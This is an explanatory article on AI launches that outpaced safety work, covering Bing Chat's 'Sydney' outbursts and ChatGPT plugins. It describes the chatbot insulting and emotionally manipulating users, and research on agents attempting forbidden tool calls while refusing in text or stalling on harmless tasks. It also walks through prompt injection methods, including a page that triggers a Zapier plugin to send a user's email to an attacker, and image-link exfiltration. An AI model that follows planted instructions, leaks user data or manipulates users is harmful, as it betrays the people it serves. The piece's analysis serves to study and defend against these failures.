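# AI product launches that came before their safety research, from Bing Chat to computer use

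## What does it mean for a launch to outpace safety research?

A product launch outpaces safety research when a company gives an AI model a new way to act before anyone has a tested defence against the harms that come with it. The main cases are four additions since 2023: long open-ended chat inside a search engine (Microsoft's Bing Chat), plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside pages and services, realistic speech, and models that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Each is an affordance, meaning something new that a product lets a model do or be exposed to. A mitigation is a measure that makes a known harm less frequent or less severe. It can be part of the model, the software around it or the terms of access.

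### How a chat model learns to behave

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the making of an AI product into stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's connections whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of behaving. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and the training procedure reinforces the kind they prefer. Chat models learn to refuse requests such as help with fraud mostly during post-training.

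After that, developers combine the model with a chat window, content filters, web access and other software to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. The order matters because a company can add web access or tools in the surrounding software without revisiting the training that taught the model what to decline.

That training carries over only partly to tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models by giving each the same harmful requests in plain chat and again with tools available, such as tools for placing a trade or retrieving a patient's record. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% (for Command R 7B) and 52% (for Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Adding a safety reminder to the standing instructions lowered the rate for Llama 3.1 70B from 37% to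 11%, but it didn't close the gap for any of the five models. These models are fairly small, and the tool versions of the prompts explicitly named the tools, so the wording may account for some of the effect.

More capable models can also attempt actions that they refuse in text. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found runs in all six where the model attempted a forbidden tool call but declined the request in its final text. They counted 219 such runs even under explicit safety instructions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports an older result from Kumar and colleagues, in which harmful requests succeeded 12% of the time with GPT-4o in chat and 74% of the time when made directly to a browser agent built on the same model.

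Some harms have no equivalent in chat. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where the harm was visible only on the screens they passed through. Open-weight and flagship agents carried out the harm in 71% to 92% of these tasks without step-by-step reasoning, and in 18% to 52% with it. They also finished nearly all of the harmless counterparts, so they were able to do this kind of work and weren't refusing everything.

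### Prompt injection

Web access also exposes a model to text by strangers, as does reading emails or documents. In early chat systems, the person who wrote the text was also the person the model was supposed to serve. Text from other people allows prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

A mild case comes from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025). A user asks an assistant to research apartments against a list of criteria. One listing contains a planted instruction to choose that apartment whatever the user prefers. If the attack works, the user gets a worse recommendation and probably never learns why. The same trick, aimed at an assistant with access to email, can end with a stranger holding the user's bank statements. Underneath lies a property of language models that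 David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, puts bluntly: the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, only a next piece of text to predict. (David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.)

### Red-teaming and system cards

Companies look for such problems by red-teaming, which is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. The testers may work for the developer or come from outside. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces OpenAI's use of outside testers back to DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. Testers of the DALL-E systems found a category of inputs that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system.

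The same paper describes a trade-off in when to test a model. Testers who get an early version may be testing something that will change before release. Only the deployed product, with its tools, policy enforcement and monitoring, fully represents what users face, and by then they already have it. Even a careful developer will therefore learn some things only after launch.

The developer reports the risks, tests and mitigations in a system card. Many people still use the older term "model card", and the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the two as overlapping in practice. The card is usually the first place an outsider can look for a before-and-after figure showing whether a mitigation worked, but the company that wants to launch writes it. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model,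 and a system or model card can fulfil this duty, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

### Five dates

"They shipped it too early" is a hard complaint to compare across products. Five dates make it easier:

1. Someone first describes the risk in public.
2. The product launches.
3. The first public failure occurs.
4. The first mitigation ships.
5. A mitigation ships whose effect on the main harm someone has measured.

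The warning time runs from the description to the launch. The safety lag runs from the launch to the measured mitigation.

In an invented example, a travel company launches an assistant that reads hotel reviews and books a room. Months earlier, a researcher had pointed out that hotel owners could plant instructions in the reviews. Soon after launch, a newspaper finds the assistant booking a hotel that nobody asked for. The company adds a notice telling users to check their bookings, but a later test finds that the notice makes no difference. The following summer, the company ships a retrained model, which lowers the attack success rate (the share of attacks that make the model do what the attacker wants) from 40% to 8% on a fixed set of test attacks.

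| Event | Invented date | Days from launch |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher describes the risk | 4 March 2024 | −211 |
| Assistant launches | 1 October 2024 | 0 |
| First public failure | 9 October 2024 | 8 |
| First mitigation (the notice) | 22 October 2024 | 21 |
| Measured mitigation (the retrained model) | 10 June 2025 | 252 |

The warning time is 211 days and the safety lag is 252 days. A reader of the company's announcements would have put the delay at three weeks. The fifth date is the day the mitigation shipped, even if it was tested later, so the lag would have dropped to 21 days if the test had shown that the notice worked. The lag is zero if a measured mitigation ships with the product, and the warning time is negative if nobody described the risk until after the launch.

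The date of the first public failure isn't used in either calculation, but it helps explain the results. In the hypothetical case, 13 days of bad publicity led to a notice after 211 days of warning had led to nothing.

With real products, the first date is often the hardest to fix because it depends on how narrowly the risk is defined. On 12 September 2022, Willison (2022) published *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, which described examples Riley Goodside had posted the day before. In them, text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. The attacker in those examples was the application's own user. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, an attacker with no access to the system plants instructions in a page that the model later retrieves for someone else. They called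 this line of attack completely uninvestigated. For a chatbot that reads web pages, the choice between the two descriptions changes the warning time by about five months, so any figure for warning time should be given with the description it counts from.

### Three causes of lag

A lag of 252 days can arise in quite different ways, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes nobody knew of the risk before launch. Developers can look for such risks through open-ended red-teaming, or through a release small enough that the first failures reach few people. Ahmad and colleagues find outside testers particularly valuable for this when a system gains new tools or a new form of interaction and reliable benchmarks do not yet exist. Delaying the product does not help by itself, because there is no known problem to work on in the meantime.

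In other cases the risk is publicly known, but no technique works well enough against it. Four days after his first post, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022): "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" He wanted to be confident that he could secure such software before committing to ship it. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues found that effective mitigations were still lacking. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the company's chief information security officer listed the new defences but still called prompt injection an unsolved problem, in a statement that Willison reproduced.

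A three-month delay would do very little to reduce a risk like that unless somebody used the time for research, and nobody can say beforehand how long the research will take. A company that does not want to wait can launch a product with fewer capabilities, such as an assistant that reads pages but cannot spend money. David C also says that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

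In the least flattering case, a safety technique existed and the company did not ship it. David C offers an older parallel in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Public descriptions of the attack date from the 1990s, and parameterised queries prevent it by stopping the database from reading a visitor's input as a command. Yet attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had dealt with the risk. The defaults changed only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. Here a short delay, a checklist or a legal duty would have done a great deal of good, because the remaining work was ordinary engineering.

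A product can launch without an existing safeguard and also before a better one has been developed. Greshake and colleagues observed that some products in 2023 did not apply existing input filters to the pages their models retrieved, and they thought the filters were probably brittle.

The distinction also matters when assigning blame. Bengio and colleagues write that the pace of AI development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. That is a good explanation for why a company left out a safety technique that already existed. It is a much weaker explanation when nobody had invented the technique, although a company in a hurry may also have funded less of the research. Anyone who argues that a company should have waited six months needs to say what would have happened in that time.

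### Limits of the measure

The fifth date marks the first measured improvement, which can be small. A company that cuts an attack success rate from 40% to 39% has, strictly, reached it. This problem is acute for prompt injection. David C expects reduction at best and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it, and OpenAI itself expects to strengthen its defences continuously over the long term. Any report of a lag should therefore also give the remaining attack success rate. In the invented case, 8% of the test attacks still worked on day 252.

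The remaining rate depends on who was attacking. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of manipulation con artists use, more than simple orders to ignore earlier instructions. A mitigation that scores well against simple orders could therefore leave users about as exposed as before. Bengio and colleagues describe this general problem as an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system performs, or what risk it poses, in use.

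A developer can also lower the rate of harm by making the product do less. In the *SEAM* tests, one configuration of GPT-6.1-sol carried out the harm in only 0.2% of runs, but in 93% of runs it looped until it hit the step limit. Claude Opus 5, which also did far less harm than the open-weight agents, stopped on 24% to 33% of the harmless tasks. The lower harm rates still have value, but a company will be tempted to loosen a mitigation that blocks a quarter of legitimate work.

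An average lag over four famous launches is a poor guide to the typical launch, and probably too high, because people tend to remember the launches that went wrong. Few remember that OpenAI fixed a flaw in DALL-E before release, which would count as a lag of zero if OpenAI had measured the effect of the fix. Popular products also attract more people who try to break them, so their failures are found sooner and become more widely known. No complete register exists to correct for this. Even for scams and other well-documented misuse of AI-generated content, Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on prevalence and severity is limited.

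## What went wrong when Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing?

Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, with a chatbot that ran on a model from OpenAI. People who had used Bing to look things up could now have long, open-ended conversations with it. Over the following week, the chatbot produced insults, accusations and a declaration of love in some of those conversations, and on 17 February Microsoft limited every conversation to five questions. A user in India had complained about much the same behaviour 76 days before the launch.

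### The complaint from India

On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's public support forum about a rude chatbot named Sydney. According to *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), the trouble began when Gupta compared the chatbot with a robot called Sofia. After Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed".

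A second tester later posted similar replies in the same thread. He claimed he had access from the second week of December to the first week of January, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. Semafor found that the customer service representative who answered on the forum didn't recognise the product and asked whether the post was about Bing.

Mollman could not confirm that the quoted replies were genuine, though they closely resemble what other people saw in February. Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's exchange but confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. It described Sydney as a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. If that account was complete, the complaint concerned an older model and was weaker evidence about the one Microsoft launched. In 2024 Microsoft changed its account of the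 Indian tests.

The thread became widely known only around 20 February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, a designer at the mapping company Nomic, pointed it out. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, had claimed on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". Semafor reported that he later acknowledged his team had apparently missed some cases.

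### The first ten days

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited number of desktop users and put everyone else on a waitlist, according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*. Strange conversations soon appeared online. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* quotes one in which the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and that a film already in cinemas had not come out, then called the user "wrong, confused, and rude". *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) describes an exchange with the Washington Post in which the chatbot claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist.

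The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, who published his account on 16 February. The chatbot had declared its love for him, tried to convince him that he was unhappily married, and written about hacking computers and spreading misinformation. Roose wrote that he was too unsettled to sleep afterwards, according to GeekWire. These reports describe nothing worse than distress and embarrassment, but the chatbot Gupta used had also written "You are alone and powerless", which would be a terrible thing to show a person in crisis.

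Microsoft first explained the problems on the evening of 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week. It said they occurred in sessions of 15 or more questions and suggested two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it. It hadn't fully expected people to use the chat for "social entertainment", and a few sessions had lasted two hours.

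Two days later Microsoft capped the chat at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Users asked for longer chats, and on 21 February Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced higher limits of 6 and 60. The next day Microsoft announced that the chatbot was coming to smartphones (O'Brien, *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*, 2023). Digital Trends (2023) recorded two further increases, Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023) a third, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) a fourth.

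| Date in 2023 | Days from launch | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 14 | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 17 | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 29 | 10 | 120 |
| By 14 March | 35 | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 52 | 20 | 200 |

### What Microsoft had tested, and what it missed

Microsoft did a good deal of safety work before the launch. *The new Bing* (2023), a Microsoft paper last updated in April, dates the start of this work to late summer 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 without any added safeguards. A team of specialists then ran numerous rounds of red-teaming on the Bing chat itself, and other testers used it as ordinary people would and looked for faults.

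There was also an automated part. Sarah Bird, a leader of Microsoft's responsible AI work, said at the launch that the company had developed a new way of using generative tools to identify risks and to train the chatbot's responses, TechHQ reported. The April paper sets out what is probably a later version of the same method:

1. Specialists write templates for conversations that could lead to a given type of harmful content.
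2. A second chatbot follows the templates, plays the part of a user and holds simulated conversations with Bing.
3. GPT-4 labels the conversations as harmful or harmless, using guidelines adapted from those that expert linguists follow.
4. Staff compare the labels with human ones and refine the guidelines until the two largely agree.
5. Microsoft calculates from the labels how well Bing avoids harmful content.

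The method lets a company check thousands of conversations each time it changes the product, but someone has to think of a type of conversation before it can go into a template. Microsoft's metrics covered jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), claims the search results didn't support, and harmful content such as hateful speech, violence and self-harm. A chatbot that tells a columnist to leave his wife doesn't fit easily under any of these, and a tester who thinks of Bing as a search engine has little reason to spend two hours discussing its feelings. The paper doesn't say why testing missed this behavior, so this explanation is an inference. It also doesn't say how long the simulated conversations were.

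Microsoft said that internal testing would not typically find such "long and intricate" sessions, and that it was running an open preview to find them. The usage figures give this some support. Microsoft reported that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, and a spokesperson told Prakash that 90% had fewer than 15. Sessions long enough to cause trouble therefore made up between 1% and 10% of the total. A million conversations would include 10,000 to 100,000 such sessions, although only a few may have turned hostile.

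The rarity of long conversations among users is also a weak excuse, because a tester can hold one on purpose, and fifty turns with a simulated user take only some computing time. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, telling Axios that "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". They may be right that the full range of human behaviour only shows up in real use. But Microsoft already had real use to learn from. Testers in India had got hostile replies from the chatbot and reported them on Microsoft's own website, and the people preparing the launch apparently didn't read the reports.

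### How a turn cap works

A turn cap takes away the condition under which the failure occurs. It does not change the model.

Each time a user sends a message, the system builds the model's input from four parts listed by Microsoft: the new message, the recent conversation history, some of the top search results and the "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions about how to behave. The model then produces text that fits this input. The history is empty on the first turn, but by the thirtieth it may hold a long quarrel, and a hostile reply can be a fairly natural way to continue it. With a cap of five turns, the model never receives more than four earlier exchanges. When the session ends, the system clears the history and the user starts again with the same model.

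A cap like this is quick and easy to add, because nobody has to retrain the model or know exactly why the failure happens. But it doesn't prevent a bad reply on the third turn, and it cuts off harmless long conversations along with the bad ones, which is what users complained about. Any other product built on the same model also needs its own cap.

By 14 March Microsoft allowed 15 turns, the length it had linked to the trouble a month earlier, and by the end of the month it allowed 20. The cap could no longer have been the main protection, so Microsoft was either relying on other changes or accepting some risk. Microsoft did make other changes. Mollman reported that Bing began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney. Users could choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones, which Microsoft presented as a way to get the type of chat they wanted. Microsoft also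 said it was improving the model. By June it had taken several months of work to get the chatbot through long conversations without outbursts, according to Dixit (2023), in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, an account of reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

On the five-date scheme, Microsoft shipped the first mitigation on day 10. The safety lag is harder to state because Microsoft's announcements of the caps don't include the rate of hostile replies before and after. A cap of five questions rules out sessions of fifteen, but that doesn't show how many hostile replies remained in shorter ones. Microsoft may well have the figures, since it says it updates its measurements whenever it changes a mitigation. Without them, one can say only that a stopgap took ten days and that the chatbot needed months of further work before it could hold long conversations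 again.

The warning time was 76 days if Gupta's post counts as the first description of the risk. A broader description, that users will provoke a public chatbot into saying awful things, goes back at least to 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay after it began posting racist and sexist messages.

### Why did the model behave like this?

The first explanation, long context, has the most evidence behind it. Microsoft could see its own logs and found that the trouble was concentrated in long sessions. But this is a correlation, and long sessions differ from short ones in other ways. For example, people who chat for two hours are often trying to provoke a reaction. Microsoft's remark about tone also suggests a cause that can operate early in a conversation. Gupta describes the chatbot turning rude after an unflattering comparison and does not mention an especially long chat.

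A second possible explanation is that Bing's model was fine-tuned differently from ChatGPT's. Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, and Microsoft confirms that it had worked with the model for months to build "a customized set of capabilities" for search. Post-training shapes most of a chat model's conversational behavior, so different fine-tuning could have made Bing easier to draw into arguments. The Decoder noted how tame ChatGPT seemed by comparison. But the idea that a difference in fine-tuning caused the hostility is conjecture.

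The third possibility is that news stories about the chatbot affected its behavior. Search results go into the model's input, so a user who asked about Sydney in mid-February could have caused the system to fetch stories about Sydney's outbursts, and the model might then have continued in the same character. The system could certainly retrieve such stories, but their role in the outbursts is conjecture too. They also cannot explain how the episode began, because there was no news coverage of Sydney in November. At most, they made things worse once they began to appear.

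These explanations are compatible, since a model with weak post-training might behave well for ten turns and badly after thirty. Running the same long conversations on the early model and the public GPT-4, with and without search, would do much to separate the explanations.

### The safety board and the Indian test

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board for catching problems of this sort. Microsoft (2023) described it in a response to a request from the UK government, and said the two companies had established its processes in 2021. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold had to be reviewed before its first release or its deployment in a product. Staff gave the board detailed documents on the risks they had found, measured and reduced, with adversarial testing and outside evaluation where appropriate. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished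 product. Microsoft named GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the joint process.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a less orderly process to the New York Times columnist who had published the conversation with Sydney (Roose, 2024). He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained an unreleased GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider rollout.

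Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first said that the tests in India had used no OpenAI models and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the GPT-4 technology Microsoft released in early 2023. The NZ Herald's version of the article has only this denial. After publication, Shaw corrected himself, telling Roose that Bing had run "a small flight", meaning a trial on a subset of users, and that some of the answers in it came from an early form of GPT-4. He added that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but that they received approval later.

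Microsoft has confirmed the central claim, that an early GPT-4 reached users in India without prior review. Kokotajlo's further claim, about what the board knew and failed to do, is secondhand, and Shaw's statement doesn't address it. None of these accounts shows that Gupta was talking to the early GPT-4. The country and the year match, but Microsoft had been running older chat models in India since 2020. If he was, Microsoft had a written example of the February failure before Christmas, from an early version of the same model.

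In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave more detail in The New Yorker about who knew of the test, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary of their findings, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam wrongly says that Microsoft admitted the test only after The New Yorker's article; the Times had printed the admission in 2024.

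The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey also writes in a book that Altman failed to tell the directors about the test in India. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt, he told them in winter 2022 that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. Toner has said publicly that Altman withheld information from the directors for years and that they learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI replied, as reported in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, that a law firm had reviewed the directors' 2023 decision to dismiss Altman and found that it was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That reply does not address whether anyone told the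 directors about the test in India.

The Indian test may have gone without review because the people running it didn't see a trial on a small share of users in one country as a "release". If so, the rule missed the chatbot's first real users. That reading is speculative, but any review that depends on staff recognising a release and submitting it can fail in the same way. By Microsoft's account, the February launch did have approval, and the chatbot still failed within days. A review of the Indian test would have helped only if it had led somebody to look at what users there were reporting.

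### OpenAI's reported warning

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the main launch. According to Dixit, OpenAI's team cautioned against rushing an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing because it would be hard to minimize inaccurate and strange replies, but Microsoft went ahead. Dixit does not name the people who gave the warning or say how long they wanted Microsoft to wait. The two companies were by then competitors as well as partners, and after a public embarrassment each had some interest in blaming the other for the haste.

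Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly defended early release. The day after the cap, he wrote in a thread quoted in Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* that showing such tools to the world "while still somewhat broken" was critical to getting them right. Someone can hold that view and still think a particular product needs another month. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, defended the preparation. Semafor quotes him saying that researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied the potential harms together, and that much of the work was "without precedent".

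The cap shipped two days after Microsoft first described the problem in public, so Microsoft could have added it before the launch if it had known it was needed. A delay of a few weeks at most would have been enough to find out, by running some simulated conversations to fifty turns and searching the support forum for complaints about Sydney. Making the model reliable in long conversations was a much bigger job, but Microsoft could have launched with the five-turn limit in place and raised it as the model improved.

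## What did ChatGPT plugins expose that nothing yet protected?

OpenAI launched plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, about six weeks after Microsoft launched the new Bing. Plugins let the chatbot use outside services to search for flights, read web pages or fetch a user's email. This put text written by strangers into the same conversation as users' private data, and nothing reliably stopped the model from following instructions in the strangers' text. By 19 May, a researcher had shown that instructions on a web page could make ChatGPT send a summary of the user's latest email to an outsider.

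### How a plugin worked

A plugin consisted of two files and a server. The manifest held the plugin's name and two descriptions of what it did, one for people and one for the model. The API specification listed the requests that the server would accept and the data each request needed. Both relied on ordinary English. Kayak, a travel site, told the model that its plugin could search flights, stays and rental cars or recommend places within a budget. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2024), in *LLM Platform Security*, describe how a request then moved through the system:

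1. The user enabled the plugin from ChatGPT's plugin store.
2. ChatGPT added the plugin's description and its list of requests to the model's prompt.
3. The user asked for something, such as a flight to Lisbon.
4. The model chose a plugin whose description fitted the question.
5. The model filled in the request and ChatGPT sent it to the plugin's server. The response came back as text, which the model read and turned into an answer.

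The model chose when to run a plugin based on everything in its prompt, rather than by a fixed rule. The prompt included text from other people, such as the plugin's description, which its developer wrote, and the plugin's response, which could contain anything. If a plugin fetched web pages, it passed on whatever their authors had written, even when the plugin's developer was honest.

Suppose a user has enabled two plugins, one that reads web pages and one that reads the user's mailbox. Instructions on a hostile page can lead the model to look up an email and then visit an address that carries the contents back to the attacker. The attack needs both plugins, since the mailbox plugin alone gives the page's author no way into the conversation, and the web plugin alone lets the page distort the answer but not reach the mailbox. Each plugin does what its developer built it to do. Security researchers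 call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

A mailbox plugin brings in strangers' text just as a web plugin does, because anyone can send an email. But a web page is an easier place to leave instructions that will reach many people at once. A reviewer who tests the two plugins separately will find nothing wrong with either.

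### What OpenAI and outside researchers knew

Greshake and colleagues posted their paper on indirect prompt injection on 23 February 2023, 28 days before ChatGPT plugins launched. Willison had first posted about the direct form in September 2022, 192 days before the launch. In their May 2023 revision, Greshake and colleagues reported working attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built with GPT-4. The Bing sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page on the screen, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. They also described what an attacker might want from such a system, including stolen data, fraud, slanted summaries, and emails that make an assistant pass the same instructions on to other people.

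These demonstrations showed that the attacks could work, but not how often they would. The researchers had built some of the targets themselves, so in March 2023 a sceptic could reasonably have expected a finished commercial product to be harder to attack.

OpenAI's own tests should have removed most of that doubt. In its launch post, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the company said that red-teamers inside and outside OpenAI had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. It listed several safeguards:

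- OpenAI's own browsing plugin could retrieve pages but not submit forms, ran apart from the rest of the company's systems and showed users which sites it had visited.
- The code interpreter, OpenAI's other plugin, ran programs in a sealed environment with no internet access.
- Users chose which outside plugins to enable.
- Access began with a small number of developers and paying subscribers, in line with OpenAI's policy of releasing systems in steps and learning from their use.

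The first two measures protected OpenAI's own plugins, but most of the private data came through plugins from outside companies. The browser limit also left a gap, because a page request can carry data out in its URL. OpenAI acknowledged that the limit reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. The company also mentioned measures to restrict "risky plugin behaviors" but didn't specify them. None of the safeguards it specified prevented text from one outside plugin from triggering another, and it didn't report how often attacks succeeded with or without them.

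### The demonstrations of May 2023

OpenAI began releasing plugins and browsing to the public on 12 May, according to *Testing a Red Team’s Claim of a Successful “Injection Attack” of ChatGPT-4* (Losey, 2023). Within days Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had added instructions to the transcript of one of his own YouTube videos and asked ChatGPT to summarise it through a plugin. ChatGPT followed the instructions, telling a joke and calling itself a genie (Tom's Hardware, *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*). A week later Tom's Hardware reported, in *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, that instructions placed in web pages and PDFs also worked.

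Rehberger also found that a web page could trigger a second plugin. When he opened a page through ChatGPT, text on it made the Expedia plugin search for flights without any further action from him. He then looked for a plugin with access to more valuable data and chose Zapier's, which could read a user's email, files and Slack messages. With that plugin and a web reader enabled, visiting his page made ChatGPT fetch the latest email, summarise it and send the summary to his server. On 19 May, Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of private data leaving through plugins. That was 57 days after plugins launched but only a week after their public release.

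These were a researcher's tests, and the 2023 reports don't describe any thefts by criminals. There was at least one accident, though. A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had unexpectedly posted an issue to the code-hosting site GitHub during a conversation with two plugins enabled, Link Reader for reading pages and Chat with Code for working with GitHub. No attacker seems to have been involved.

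### What each repair fixed

| Date | Repair | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after 19 May 2023 | Zapier adds a confirmation step | One plugin |
| Summer 2023 | OpenAI requires plugins to ask users before taking an action | Actions by all plugins, on paper |
| Summer 2023 | OpenAI removes Chat with Code | One plugin |
| After summer 2023 | OpenAI and two developers patch flaws found by Salt Security | Installation and sign-in |
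| By 21 December 2023 | OpenAI checks image addresses before loading them | Part of one leak path, in the web version |
| By 2024 | Actions inside custom GPTs replace plugins | The product, but not the weakness |

Zapier acted quickly, and Rehberger praised the company in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*. He noted that the confirmation had to verify the user's identity, because planted instructions could otherwise get ChatGPT to follow a confirmation link in the chat by itself. A confirmation step requires a person to approve the action, which helps even if the model has already followed the planted instructions. It also interrupts the user, and a plugin that requires approval for every action is much less convenient.

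OpenAI's store rule was meant to extend the same protection to every plugin that took actions. Iqbal and colleagues describe it as covering requests that might alter a user's data, but the thefts Rehberger demonstrated consisted of reading an email and opening a page. A plugin could therefore follow the rule and still help leak a user's emails.

Enforcement was a separate problem. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth, a standard way for a user to give one service access to an account on another. He sampled some of the 51 and could still exploit several. Through one of them, Chat with Code, a hostile page could copy a user's private code or make the user's private GitHub projects public. By then he had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times, with little response.

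OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin within hours of the accidental GitHub post reaching the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. OpenAI said the plugin broke the rule on confirmation. Rehberger noted in *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, on Embrace The Red, that other plugins stayed vulnerable.

Case-by-case removal was unlikely to keep up with the store's growth. Twelve companies had plugins at launch. The store had 268 plugins on 6 June and more than 800 by August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Link Reader Disappears From ChatGPT Plugin Store* (2023). Rehberger counted 445 plugins, which make 98,790 possible pairs. Iqbal and colleagues write that OpenAI had assigned a single reviewer to the store.

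The flaws that Salt Security reported in 2023 and published in 2024 were conventional software mistakes that did not involve planted instructions. SecurityWeek describes three. A crafted link could install an attacker's plugin on a victim's ChatGPT account without the victim's confirmation, and the plugin would then receive what the victim typed. A flaw in AskTheCode, another GitHub plugin, let an attacker take over a victim's GitHub account without a click from the victim. A third flaw, in how several plugins handled sign-in, could also let an attacker take over an account. The companies patched the flaws over the following months. The patches seem to have been effective, but they did not fix the flaws that Greshake and colleagues had described.

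### The leak through image links

One leak didn't need a second plugin. When ChatGPT displayed an image in an answer, the user's browser requested it from an address the model had written, and that address could contain text from the conversation. Planted instructions could therefore make the browser send part of the chat to an attacker's server without the user clicking anything. Plugins made this far more serious because they let the instructions arrive from a web page.

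Roman Samoilenko noticed the problem in late March 2023. Rehberger found it independently and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April, more than a month before the company released plugins to the public. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, his post on the leak, he says OpenAI told him that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no change. In *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, on Embrace The Red, he writes that he sent OpenAI a draft of a further article on 23 September and got only an automated reply.

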